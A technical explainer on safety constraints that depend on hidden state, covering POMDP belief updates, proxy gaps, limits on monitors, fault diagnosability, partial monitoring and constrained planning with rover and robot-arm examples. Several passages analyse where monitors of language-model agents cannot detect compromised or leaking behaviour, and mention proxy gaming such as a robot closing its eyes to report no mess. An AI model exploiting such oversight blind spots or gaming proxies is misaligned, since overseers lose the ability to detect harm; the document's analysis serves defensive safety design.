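# When safety constraints cannot be checked from what the agent observes

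## What it means for a constraint to lie outside the agent's observations

A safety constraint is a requirement that a system must meet whatever task it performs. Some constraints concern things the system can measure, such as its own speed. Others depend on facts its sensors do not detect, so the system can violate them without any sign of it in its data. Researchers in robotics, control theory and machine learning have developed methods for such cases, many of them based on a model of decision-making from operations research.

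In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold an opaque bottle over a plate without spilling. The bottle could be full of rice or empty, and the arm's colour camera gave the same picture either way. A tilt that is harmless with an empty bottle scatters rice over the plate when the bottle is full. The camera shows a spill only once grains have left the bottle, and by then the arm has broken the constraint. Kim et al. call this a prediction gap. They also had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a limit of 72°C. A colour camera gives poor evidence of a breach even while the wax is overheating, which they call an estimation gap.

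### States, histories and beliefs

The *state* is a description of the world at one moment, complete enough for the task: where the arm is, how far it has tilted the bottle, whether there is rice inside. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver at that moment. The *hidden state* is the part of the state that matters for safety and that the agent does not observe directly. The *history* is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far,

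$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and a *policy* is a rule that turns the history into the next action, or into probabilities over actions. A *cost* $c(s,a)$ is a number charged for taking action $a$ in state $s$, for instance 1 for a spill and 0 otherwise. A *constraint* is a limit on cost. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, write it in the usual form, as a limit on the expected total:

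$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the amount allowed and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later costs less weight. The cost is a function of the state, while the policy is a function of the history. When the cost depends on the hidden state, the requirement is a *hidden-state constraint*.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) combines these pieces in one model. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account. A POMDP has states, actions, observations, a reward for doing the task, and two sets of probabilities. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, which depends on nothing earlier than $s$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability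 of observing $o$ after action $a$ has brought the world to $s'$. Whoever builds the model must supply both functions, including how often each sensor errs.

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator maintains a *belief* $b$, a probability distribution over states given the history. If the estimator computes the belief correctly, nothing further in the history helps to predict the current state, so the policy can work from the belief alone. After action $a$ and observation $o$ the new belief is

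$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

To update its belief, the agent computes the probability of each possible next state from its old belief and its action. It then multiplies each probability by the probability of the observation in that state and rescales the results to sum to one.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A rover stands before a tunnel that is rocky with probability 0.5, and its terrain sensor is right 80% of the time. Looking does not change the tunnel, so only the sensor reading changes the rover's belief that the tunnel is rocky. If the sensor reads "rocky", the weight on a rocky tunnel is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the weight on a clear one is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the new belief is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second "rocky" reading,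 if its error were independent of the first, would raise the belief to about 0.94, while a "clear" reading would return it to 0.5. If rocks do damage worth 10, the expected damage from driving in at a belief of 0.8 is 8. This exceeds the paper's limit of 5, but a standard planner may still send the rover in.

Now suppose the sensor is right only half the time. The two weights are equal, and the belief stays at 0.5 after any number of readings. In the same way, the colour camera's images of the bottle before the pour don't change the belief. Changing it would take a different kind of observation, such as the feel of the bottle's weight, or an action that produces one. A POMDP has no separate category for such actions. As Kaelbling and colleagues note, every action both changes the world and provides information, even if the robot learns only that the corridor was a dead end and it has hit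 the wall.

An agent may be able to infer from its history what it cannot tell from its current observation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells, one of them a goal that the agent recognises and three that look identical. The agent starts with equal belief in each of the three. It tries to move east twice, each attempt succeeding with probability 0.9, and does not see the goal. It now assigns probability 0.736 to being in the easternmost cell, even though that cell looks the same as the other two. A test of whether a constraint lies outside the agent's observations therefore has to use the whole history.

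A belief assigns probability only to the states in the model. If the designer never listed "full" and "empty" as possible states, the calculation still runs without error but leaves them out. Kim and colleagues distinguish "known unknowns", which a state estimator can track, from "unknown unknowns", which are missing from the representation. They argue that systems that learn their own states from camera data are prone to unknown unknowns.

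### Proxies and the violations they miss

When nobcan evaluate the true cost, designers usually set a *proxy constraint*, which is a limit on something they can measure. For the pan of wax, it might be "no visible melting". The *proxy gap* is the true cost minus the cost measured by the proxy. If the wax reaches 75°C and still looks solid, the true cost is 1, the measured cost is 0 and the gap is 1. This is an *undetected violation*, a breach of the true requirement while the proxy constraint is satisfied. The gap can also be negative, as when the proxy indicates a violation although the wax is cool enough, and the result is lost work.

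The closest published match to an undetected violation comes from text generation. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study systems that sample several answers, discard those that a learned safety model scores below a threshold, and return the remaining answer that a separate model rates highest. They use "safety hacking" to mean that the system returns an answer that passed the filter but is actually unsafe. An undetected violation is a broader notion, since wax can overheat while the picture looks reassuring even if no procedure selects for that outcome.

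Selecting behaviour by its proxy score can change the size of the gap between the proxy and the true quantity. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy for a reward as a quantity that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, meaning the behaviour the designer had in mind. In the paper's traffic simulator, the true goal is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but the correlation can break down once a learning algorithm optimises speed. The definition concerns rewards but also applies to costs, and it implies that the size of the gap depends on what the system does. In an extreme case from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it might close its eyes, which would reduce the reported cost to zero without making the office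 any cleaner.

Nobody can therefore detect a proxy gap from the proxy alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, states that identifying a divergence requires both the proxy score and a separate measure of the target. An *independent measurement* checks the true quantity using a source that does not rely on the agent's sensors or reasoning, such as a thermometer in the wax. A log of proxy readings cannot replace it, because an undetected violation appears in the log as a normal entry.

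### Bystanders, privacy and later misuse

A constraint can lie outside the agent's observations for different reasons, and the reason affects what can be done about it. When the constraint concerns a bystander, the obstacle is often physical. A parked van may hide a pedestrian from a car, for example, but a camera across the street could in principle supply the pedestrian's position. The pedestrian's condition is harder to establish, because an injury may not be visible even to a good sensor at close range.

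A system that answers questions about medical records can log every word it releases and still be unable to determine whether an answer violates a patient's privacy, because that depends on what the reader already knows or can look up. Most readers could not identify a patient from an age and a home district, but a neighbour might. The hidden state is other people's knowledge, which changes whenever somebody publishes another data set.

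When someone asks a system a chemistry question, any harm from misuse of the answer comes later, perhaps by months, and the system receives no data about it. Whether the answer violates the constraint therefore depends on events that haven't happened yet. The system can have evidence about the asker's purpose, but a student and a poisoner may type the same sentence. One can still write the problem as a POMDP that extends past the end of the conversation, but this requires transition probabilities for what strangers will do, which are much harder to estimate than the error rate of a terrain sensor.

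### When the true cost becomes visible

Even if the state stays hidden, the cost may eventually become visible to someone. Sometimes the agent receives the cost while it acts, as when a rover's wheels register damage from a rock, and the cost is then one more observation. In *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Izadi and Precup (2005) pointed out that the usual belief update ignores rewards. They found that including rewards could give faster planning and better solutions on several standard problems. The same reasoning applies to costs. However, if a harm is irreversible, a signal that arrives with it helps only on the next occasion.

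In other cases the cost is available only in training, where a simulator or an extra instrument supplies it. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, gave a learning agent camera images and a separate cost signal. Their model learned to predict the cost from a compressed summary of past images and actions, and the finished policy uses only that summary. The danger is that deployment may differ from training in ways the policy cannot detect. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured this with a simulated arm that had to reach a goal past two pillars. The policy received nine numbers describing its own position, its velocity and the goal, but nothing about the pillars. It could learn about their size only through penalties in training. Without a penalty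 for coming near a pillar, the policy learned to pass with a clearance of 9.6 mm, and when Hao enlarged the pillars from 30 mm to 55 mm in radius, fewer than 10% of attempts reached the goal without a collision. Training with a proximity penalty widened the clearance to 47.9 mm and kept the success rate with the larger pillars above 88%, though the policy was still relying on a fixed margin learned at the original size.

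An audit reveals violations later, and usually only for a sample of cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an agent that sees its reward on a small fraction of episodes while its designers judge it on all of them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) treats a more general version, in which the agent receives either the true reward or a blank. For example, when a supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same. The framework assumes that whatever supplies the rewards may withhold them but never gives false ones. A proxy constraint does not satisfy that assumption, because it returns a wrong number during an undetected violation.

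Finally, the cost may never become visible to anyone. Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem with even one permanently unobservable reward "unsolvable", because several worlds would produce the same data. Their agent assumes it is in the worst of these worlds. In their example, one path leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, the agent stops taking the second path, even if it leads to the treasure. Applied to safety costs, this rule treats an action as harmful if no evidence could ever show that it is safe. The rule is defensible when some other action has a known and acceptable cost. If the cost of every action is unobservable, and each could be equally bad, the rule doesn't help the agent choose.

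Methods for hidden-state constraints differ mainly in which of these situations they assume. Hao makes this point about two large families. Algorithms that learn under a limit on a cost signal can handle a hidden obstacle because the cost reaches the policy through training. Barrier functions and shields, which correct or block actions at run time, need information about the obstacle when they act. Neither family's guarantee holds when the signal it depends on is missing.

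### Evidence that is absent and evidence that is misread

A system can miss a breach because the breach left no trace in its observations, or because the system misread the trace. In the first case, every observation is equally probable with and without the breach, so the belief update cannot distinguish the two. Changing the software cannot help, and the remedy is another sensor, another source of information or a more cautious constraint. In the second case, the breach does change the probability of some observation, but the program discards or mislabels that observation.

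On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that she had dropped out of view of the car's lidar, its laser range sensor. But her feet and lower legs remained visible in a side camera until the car stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her, and it mistook the impact for a side collision. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The recall notice on file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, concerns the software that made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

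An investigator can often tell the two apart by giving the recorded observations to a person or another program. If either finds the breach in the same data, the evidence was there. The recording has to go back far enough to include observations the system may have discarded. A robot that watched someone fill the bottle an hour ago loses that evidence if it keeps only the last few images. Zaccaria and colleagues prove that the error from such a short memory shrinks geometrically as the memory grows, provided that new observations steadily reduce the influence of old ones. The bottle fails that condition because two robots, one that saw it filled and one that saw it emptied, can receive identical images for the next hour and should still disagree about whether it is full.

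## Find out whether the observations can settle the constraint

Before an accident happens, a designer needs to know whether the observations would contain evidence of a breach. A model of the system can supply much of the answer. The first question is whether the observations differ at all between a safe world and an unsafe one. If they do, the second is how long after a breach the difference appears. If the system must learn while it works, the third is whether its feedback depends on the cost. The order matters because if the observations never differ, neither waiting nor learning will help.

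### Two worlds that look the same

Take one world in which the constraint holds and one in which the system breaches it. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of everything the monitor observes in the safe world, over the whole history, and let $P_1$ be the same for the unsafe world. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of histories $A$:

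$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\max_A\,\lvert P_1(A)-P_0(A)\rvert .$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no histories in common.

However a monitor works inside, it raises an alarm on some set of histories $A$ and stays silent on the rest. Its false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$ and its miss rate is $1-P_1(A)$. Adding the two gives

$$P_0(A)+1-P_1(A)=1-\big(P_1(A)-P_0(A)\big)\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

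A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of such sets, so the bound covers it too. The result follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistical testing that *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents in this form. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, proves that the best detector's two error rates sum to exactly 1 minus the distance. That detector raises an alarm when the history is more probable in the unsafe world.

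Suppose the pan of wax looks glossy in 20% of episodes when it is below the temperature limit and in 50% when it is above. The distance is 0.3, so the two error rates must sum to at least 0.7. An alarm on every glossy picture reaches that minimum, with 20% false alarms and 50% misses. If the designer tolerates only 5% false alarms, the alarm will miss at least 65% of the episodes above the limit. With this camera it will miss 87.5%, because it has to ignore three out of four glossy pictures to cut false alarms to 5%.

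More observations help if their errors are independent. The rover's terrain sensor is right 80% of the time, and its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 0.4 for a single reading. Taking the majority of three readings lowers that sum to about 0.21.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove the same limit for a gate that admits or refuses proposed actions. Suppose an action, such as tilting the bottle steeply, is safe in one world and unsafe in the other. The gate's risk is the probability that it admits the action in the unsafe world. Its lost usefulness is the probability that it refuses the action in the safe world. Risk, lost usefulness and the total variation distance add up to at least 1. If the distance is 0.3, a gate that lets the arm tilt an empty bottle nine times in ten will let it tilt a full one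 at least six times in ten.

The distance depends on what the system does to gather observations. Before the pour, the colour camera gives a distance of 0, but lifting the bottle to feel its weight could bring it close to 1. A designer should therefore use the distance achieved by the best available probing action. For sensors whose readings are linear in the state with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues show that the distance grows at most with the square root of the number of observations. The distance stays at 0 if no probe makes the readings differ.

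Their theorem rules out determining from those observations, at run time, which world the system is in. It still leaves several ways to operate safely. Designers can exclude the unsafe world in advance, for instance by giving the arm only empty bottles. The gate can admit only actions that are safe in both worlds, such as a gentle tilt, or it can hand control to a separately certified fallback.

A monitor can fail even when the evidence it needs is in the observations. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had language models read an exchange in which an assistant gave a customer a personal detail, then decide whether the detail belonged to that customer or to another. A leak of this kind is a difference between two runs of the system, so a single transcript may contain no trace of it. Xu varied the amount of trace, measured as a distance. At a distance of 0, both customers' values came at random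 from the same pool, and nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. Xu then took a growing share of the leaked values from a different field, so that a "delivery address" might be a blood group. At a distance of 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%.

Most of that shortfall came from not telling the models what to look for. Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without that sentence, the average at distance 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, and the score at distance 0 stayed at chance. The most capable models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best. Newer models may use more of the available evidence at distance 1, but no model can beat chance at distance 0.

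Storing more of the same material doesn't help either. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) considers monitoring language-model agents whose transcripts have the same distribution in clean and compromised episodes. A monitor's detection rate then equals its false-alarm rate, even if it keeps and processes the entire transcript, so telling the episodes apart requires evidence from outside the transcript.

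A designer can simulate both worlds and train a classifier to tell the recordings apart. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on an equal mix, the distance is at least 0.6. A score of 50% establishes much less, because a better classifier might succeed. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a proof. Two frontier language models certified an earlier version of Xu's test as undecidable in all 40 domains. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by distrusting large values. Xu fixed the test by tossing a coin to decide which value belonged to whom, which makes the distance 0 by construction.

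### How long a diagnosis takes

Total variation distance compares how often histories occur in the two worlds, so a large distance does not guarantee the proof of a breach that a certifier may want. If every history from the unsafe world could also occur in the safe one, but such histories together made up only one in a million safe runs, the distance would be close to 1 although no single history would prove a breach.

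In the theory of fault diagnosis, an observer must be able to prove by a deadline that an error has occurred. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, considers a system that produces one observation per step and may at some step have an error that the observer cannot see. The observer *knows* that an error has occurred if every run of the system that fits the observations so far contains one. The system is *diagnosable with delay D* if, whenever an error occurs, the observer knows of it D steps later. Diagnosis is *immediate* if D is 0, and *bounded* if some fixed D is long enough for every run. It is *eventual* if the observer always finds out about an error but no fixed D is long enough for every run.

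Definitions of diagnosability vary. *Observability and Diagnosability of Finite State Systems* (De Santis and Di Benedetto, 2016) calls a system "eventually diagnosable" if diagnosis may fail during an initial period but afterwards works with a bounded delay.

Bollig compares four small systems. Each can be pictured as a panel that shows a green lamp, a red lamp or nothing at each step. In all four, the lamp stays green forever if no error occurs.

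| System | Panel from the moment of the error | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | green, green, then red for ever | bounded, 2 steps |
| S2 | green for ever | never |
| S3 | dark for one step, then green for ever | immediate |
| S4 | green for some finite time, then red for ever | eventual, no bound |

To test a given delay D, the designer looks for two runs, one with an error and one without, that produce identical observations until D steps after the error. The system fails if such a pair exists and passes otherwise. S1 fails at a delay of one step because the panel is still green, but passes at two steps because the panel is then red, which never happens without an error. S2 fails for every D. S4 does too, because for any D there is a run in which the lamp stays green for more than D steps after the error.

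S3 passes even at D = 0, but only if the observer keeps a record. Someone who looks at the panel a step later sees green, just as they would in a run without an error. The robot that forgets who filled the bottle has the same problem.

A program can carry out this search in polynomial time on a finite-state model. Bollig also proves that, with a single observer, a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when the observer of an error-free run can always confirm that nothing had gone wrong up to D steps earlier. At each step of such a run, the operator of S1 can therefore certify that the system was sound two steps earlier.

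A designer should be suspicious of a system like S4 because its guarantee rests on an assumption that the green period after an error always ends. Bollig notes that in a finite-state model without such an assumption, eventual diagnosis implies bounded diagnosis. Anyone who claims eventual diagnosis without a bound should therefore be able to say what ends the green period. Probabilities can make S4 more useful. For example, if the lamp has a 10% chance of turning red at each step after the error, the chance that it is still green after 22 steps is just under 10%.

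A constraint that can be checked when readings arrive promptly may become uncheckable when they are delayed. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) models the start-up of an air heating unit whose fan may clog. No sensor detects the clog directly, but the air-quality sensor detects dust before it and the temperature sensor detects heat after it. The designer allows three steps from clog to diagnosis. If readings take at most two steps to arrive, the monitor has the temperature reading in time. If they can take three, it may still have only the dust reading, which is also consistent with a fan that has not clogged yet.

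Even a timely diagnosis comes after the error, when the heating coil may already be permanently damaged. The designer needs to predict irreversible harm before it happens. This is possible in the heating model because every run with a dust reading leads to a clog, so an operator who receives that reading early enough can shut the unit down before it clogs. The colour camera gives no advance warning of a spill.

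### Learning when nobody reports the loss

The tests above assume a model of the system. Often nobody knows how common the dangerous state is, and the agent has to learn from experience which action to prefer. *Partial monitoring* is the theory of such learning when the agent does not see its own losses.

The theory describes a game of $n$ rounds. In each round the learner picks an action and the world supplies an outcome, which together determine a loss and a feedback symbol. The learner knows the tables that give the loss and the symbol, but it sees only the symbol. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have been best over the whole sequence. The theory concerns the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee against the worst sequence of outcomes.

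*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) showed that for almost all games with two outcomes, this regret grows in one of four ways. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes. The last column below leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

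| Class | Growth of regret | Rough size for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | $\sqrt{n}$ | 1,000 |
| Hard | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | $n$ | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a depot handles sealed parcels, some of which contain a damaged battery that may catch fire after delivery. A sorting robot can send each parcel on or hold it back. In some versions of the game, it can also have the parcel inspected at a cost $c$.

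| Loss | Harmless parcel | Dangerous parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 0 | 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 |
| Inspect | $c$ | $c$ |

Customers never report back, so sending a parcel reveals nothing. The class of the game depends on what the other actions reveal.

| Version | Feedback from "send" | Feedback from "hold" | Feedback from "inspect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held parcels stay sealed, no inspection | none | none | not available |
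| Held parcels stay sealed, costly inspection | none | none | contents |
| Staff open held parcels, no inspection | none | contents | not available |

In the version without any feedback, the robot cannot guarantee a low loss. It cannot distinguish a sequence in which every parcel is harmless from one in which every parcel is dangerous, so it behaves the same way in both. If it sends a share $s$ of the $n$ parcels on average, it loses $sn$ in the dangerous sequence and $(1-s)n$ in the harmless one. One of these losses is at least $n/2$, while the best fixed action for that sequence would have lost nothing.

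The game is hard when inspection carries a high loss. Suppose that loss, $c$, is 0.8 and a share $q$ of the parcels is dangerous. The average loss per parcel is $q$ for sending and $1-q$ for holding, and the smaller of the two is never above 0.5. An inspection is therefore worthwhile only for what the robot learns from it.

A rough calculation shows where the $n^{2/3}$ comes from. After $m$ inspections, the robot's estimate of $q$ is off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a wrong choice between sending and holding may lead to a total loss of about $n/\sqrt{m}$. The inspections add a loss of roughly $m$. The two losses balance at $m=n^{2/3}$, which is about 10,000 inspections for a million parcels.

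The game's class depends on the loss from inspecting. Lattimore and Szepesvári analyse a spam filter with the same loss table, in which the third action is to answer "don't know". The game is hard only if that answer has a loss above 1/2. If inspecting a parcel has a loss of 0.2, inspecting every parcel gives the lowest expected loss whenever between 20% and 80% of parcels are dangerous. The robot then incurs no extra loss to get information while the choice is in doubt, so the game is easy. If inspection has no loss, the robot can inspect everything and the game is trivial.

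When staff open the held parcels, the game is easy without any inspection. If sending and holding are about equally good, holding a parcel to learn its contents adds almost no loss. Researchers call this version *apple tasting*, after an orchard that can learn whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it, which makes it unsaleable. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers a current case, a service that can answer with a cheap language model or pay for a strong one. The service learns whether the cheap answer was right only if it queries the strong model.

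The game's class depends on both the loss and the feedback. Zhang and Tewari (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, study a system that ranks items and learns the relevance only of those it put at the top. If the loss depends on how many relevant items are near the top, the game is easy no matter how few items the feedback covers. If the loss counts wrongly ordered pairs, the game is hard unless the feedback covers all the items or all but one. A designer who cannot improve the feedback may still be able to make the problem easier by choosing a different loss.

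Hopelessness means that no learner can be sure of approaching the best fixed action by using that feedback, but an agent may still be able to avoid harm. For example, a robot that holds every parcel has linear regret if they all turn out to be harmless, but it never sends a dangerous one. The worst-case rule that Kazemipour and colleagues use in Monitored MDPs is a similarly cautious default.

Prior knowledge can also identify the better action when feedback cannot. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives an example with two actions that always produce the same feedback. If the unknown parameters can lie anywhere in a ball, either action might be better and the regret is linear. If they must form a probability distribution, the first action is always better and the regret is zero. At the depot, given the losses in the table,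 a reliable guarantee that fewer than 1% of parcels are dangerous would be enough to show that sending is better. It would not be enough if a fire counted a thousand times as much as a delay.

Adding a sensor changes the feedback table and may change the game's class. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) cite earlier work that modifies the definition of regret, which makes some guarantees possible even in hopeless games.

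An easy game can still be unsafe, because regret adds up losses over the whole run. A regret of 1,000 over a million parcels could include hundreds of fires. If a single breach is unacceptable, the designer has to limit the risk in every round, whatever the game's class.

### A decision procedure

1. Find the safe and unsafe worlds that are hardest to tell apart, and estimate the total variation distance between their histories under the best probing action available. If it is close to 0, do not rely on a monitor that uses those observations. Add a sensor, restrict the system to actions that are safe in both worlds, or exclude the unsafe world by design. If none of these is possible, set a proxy constraint and check it with independent measurements.

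2. If the distance is well above 0 but short of 1, maintain a belief about the hidden state. Use it to plan under a limit on expected cost, or in a safety filter. Where a monitor has to estimate the risk, it should err upwards. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor "cautious" if its estimate is never below that of an ideal monitor working from the same observations.

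3. If the distance is close to 1, compare the delay of diagnosis with the time from breach to harm. An alarm with an automatic stop is enough when the diagnosis reliably comes first. Otherwise block risky actions in advance and keep the alarm for audits.

4. If the system must learn the cost in operation, write out the loss and feedback tables. In a trivial game, fix the best action. In an easy game, use a standard partial-monitoring algorithm, with a separate cap on harm while it learns. In a hard game, budget for inspections on the order of $n^{2/3}$. In a hopeless game, choose a cautious default, or find the prior knowledge or the sensor that would change the game.

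## Write the constraint as a limit on hidden states and find a policy

When the observations give some evidence about the hidden state without settling it, a designer can still limit how much harm the system does on average, or how likely it is to do any. The usual model for this is the *constrained POMDP*. It adds to a POMDP a cost $C(s,a)$, never negative, for each action in each state, and a limit $d$ on the total. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost within the limit:

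$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^\pi(b_0)\le d .$$

Here $b_0$ is the belief before the first action, and $V_R$ and $V_C$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost. The agent does not need to observe the cost while it works, because it can compute the expected cost of action $a$ at belief $b$ as $C(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a)$. But the designer must know the cost of each action in each hidden state.

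### Four ways to state the limit

The formula limits an average over everything that might happen, taken before the agent has observed anything. Designers also use three other limits.

| Limit on | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $V_C^\pi(b_0)\le d$ |
| Probability of ever failing | $\Pr(\text{the run enters an unsafe state}\mid b_0,\pi)\le\varepsilon$ |
| Expected cost at every reachable belief | $W(h_t)+\gamma^t V_C^\pi(b_t)\le d$ for every history $h_t$ that can occur |
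| Any possible failure | $\Pr(\text{the run enters an unsafe state}\mid b_0,\pi)=0$ |

In the third row, $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the actions so far, and the other term is the expected cost still to come.

Expected cost and probability of failure differ when a run can breach the constraint more than once. Suppose one policy causes exactly one breach in every run, and another causes a hundred breaches in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both average one breach per run, but the probability that a run has any breach is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second. A limit on expected cost suits harms that add up, such as wear on a rover's wheels. A limit on probability is more natural for collisions, since the first one may end the run.

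### The rover and the tunnel

Ho and colleagues use the rover at the tunnel to show how a limit on the expected total can fail. Rocks in tunnel A do damage worth 10, and the limit is 5. Half the time the sensor reads "rocky" and the rover's belief in rocks rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The other half it reads "clear" and the belief falls to 0.2. Driving through then has an expected cost of 8 or 2, and the average is

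$$0.5\times 8+0.5\times 2=5 .$$

A policy that ignores the sensor and always takes tunnel A therefore meets the limit exactly.

Always taking A is also the best policy by this standard. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues analyse, it earns a reward of 12, while taking another tunnel, B, from the start earns 10 at the same expected cost of 5. The optimal plan therefore sends the rover into A even after a "rocky" reading, when the expected cost is 8 and switching to B would keep it within the limit. This happens in half of all runs. The lower-cost runs offset the higher-cost ones in the average, but a rover that has just had a "rocky" reading still faces the higher expected cost. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and trace it to the formula, so a better algorithm for the same problem would find the same plan.

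A limit on the probability of ever failing would not help here. The rover can hit rocks only once, so limiting its expected cost to 5 is the same as limiting its probability of hitting them to 0.5.

Planning again after each reading makes the rover safer but wastes reward. At a belief of 0.8, a new plan with a limit of 5 rules out A, and the rover switches to B. Because of this detour, the replanning rover earned 6.12 on average in simulation, while going straight to B would have earned 10. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) describes the general problem. A planner that applies the limit only at the start of its search does not account for applying it again later, so the robot's plan differs from what the robot will do.

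The recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues applies the limit at every belief that the rover could reach. One can picture it as an allowance that starts at $d$ and shrinks as the agent takes risks:

$$d(h_0)=d,\qquad d(h_{t+1})=\frac{d(h_t)-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

At every history, the expected cost still to come must not exceed the allowance. The division by $\gamma$ adjusts for discounting and has no effect in the rover example, where $\gamma=1$. Getting a reading adds no cost, so the allowance is still 5 when the belief reaches 0.8. Driving through A would then have an expected cost of 8, so the planner rejects any plan that includes it. At a belief of 0.2, the expected cost would be 2, which is within the allowance.

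The planner takes this into account from the start. Under the stricter limit, setting off for A means switching to B half the time, so that plan is worth only about 6. The planner therefore sends the rover straight to B for a reward of 10, down from 12 under the looser limit.

The amount deducted from the allowance depends on how likely the rover believed damage was when it acted. If it enters a tunnel believing the probability of rocks is 0.2 and then hits rocks, the deduction is 2, not 10, and later evidence of damage does not change it. A designer who wants discovered damage to count against the rest of the run must add a separate rule.

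Requiring zero probability of failure would avoid such surprises, but it would make a noisy sensor almost useless. After ten "clear" readings with independent errors, the probability of rocks is about one in a million. That is still above zero, so the rover could never enter tunnel A. This requirement is practical only when the agent always has an action that is safe in every state it considers possible.

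*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) takes an intermediate approach, with one tolerance for the hidden state and another for future observations. At each step, the belief must give safe states a probability of at least $\delta$. This must hold throughout the run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over future observations. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.5 and the rover always takes tunnel A. After a "clear" reading, the tunnel is safe with probability 0.8, which meets the requirement. After a "rocky" reading, the probability is 0.2, which does not. Because the "rocky" reading has probability 0.5, the policy is acceptable only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. An ordinary limit on the probability of failure averages over the readings, so it ignores how the risk differs between them.

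Ho and colleagues tested six planners on six problems, and the table shows results for three of the planners on five of the problems. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the allowance fell below zero. In the Tunnels problem, the rover chooses among three tunnels, and in RockSample, a standard benchmark, it collects rock samples of unknown quality.

| Problem | Expected total: violations, reward | Expected total with replanning: violations, reward | Recursive limit: violations, reward |
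|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |
| RockSample, small | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |

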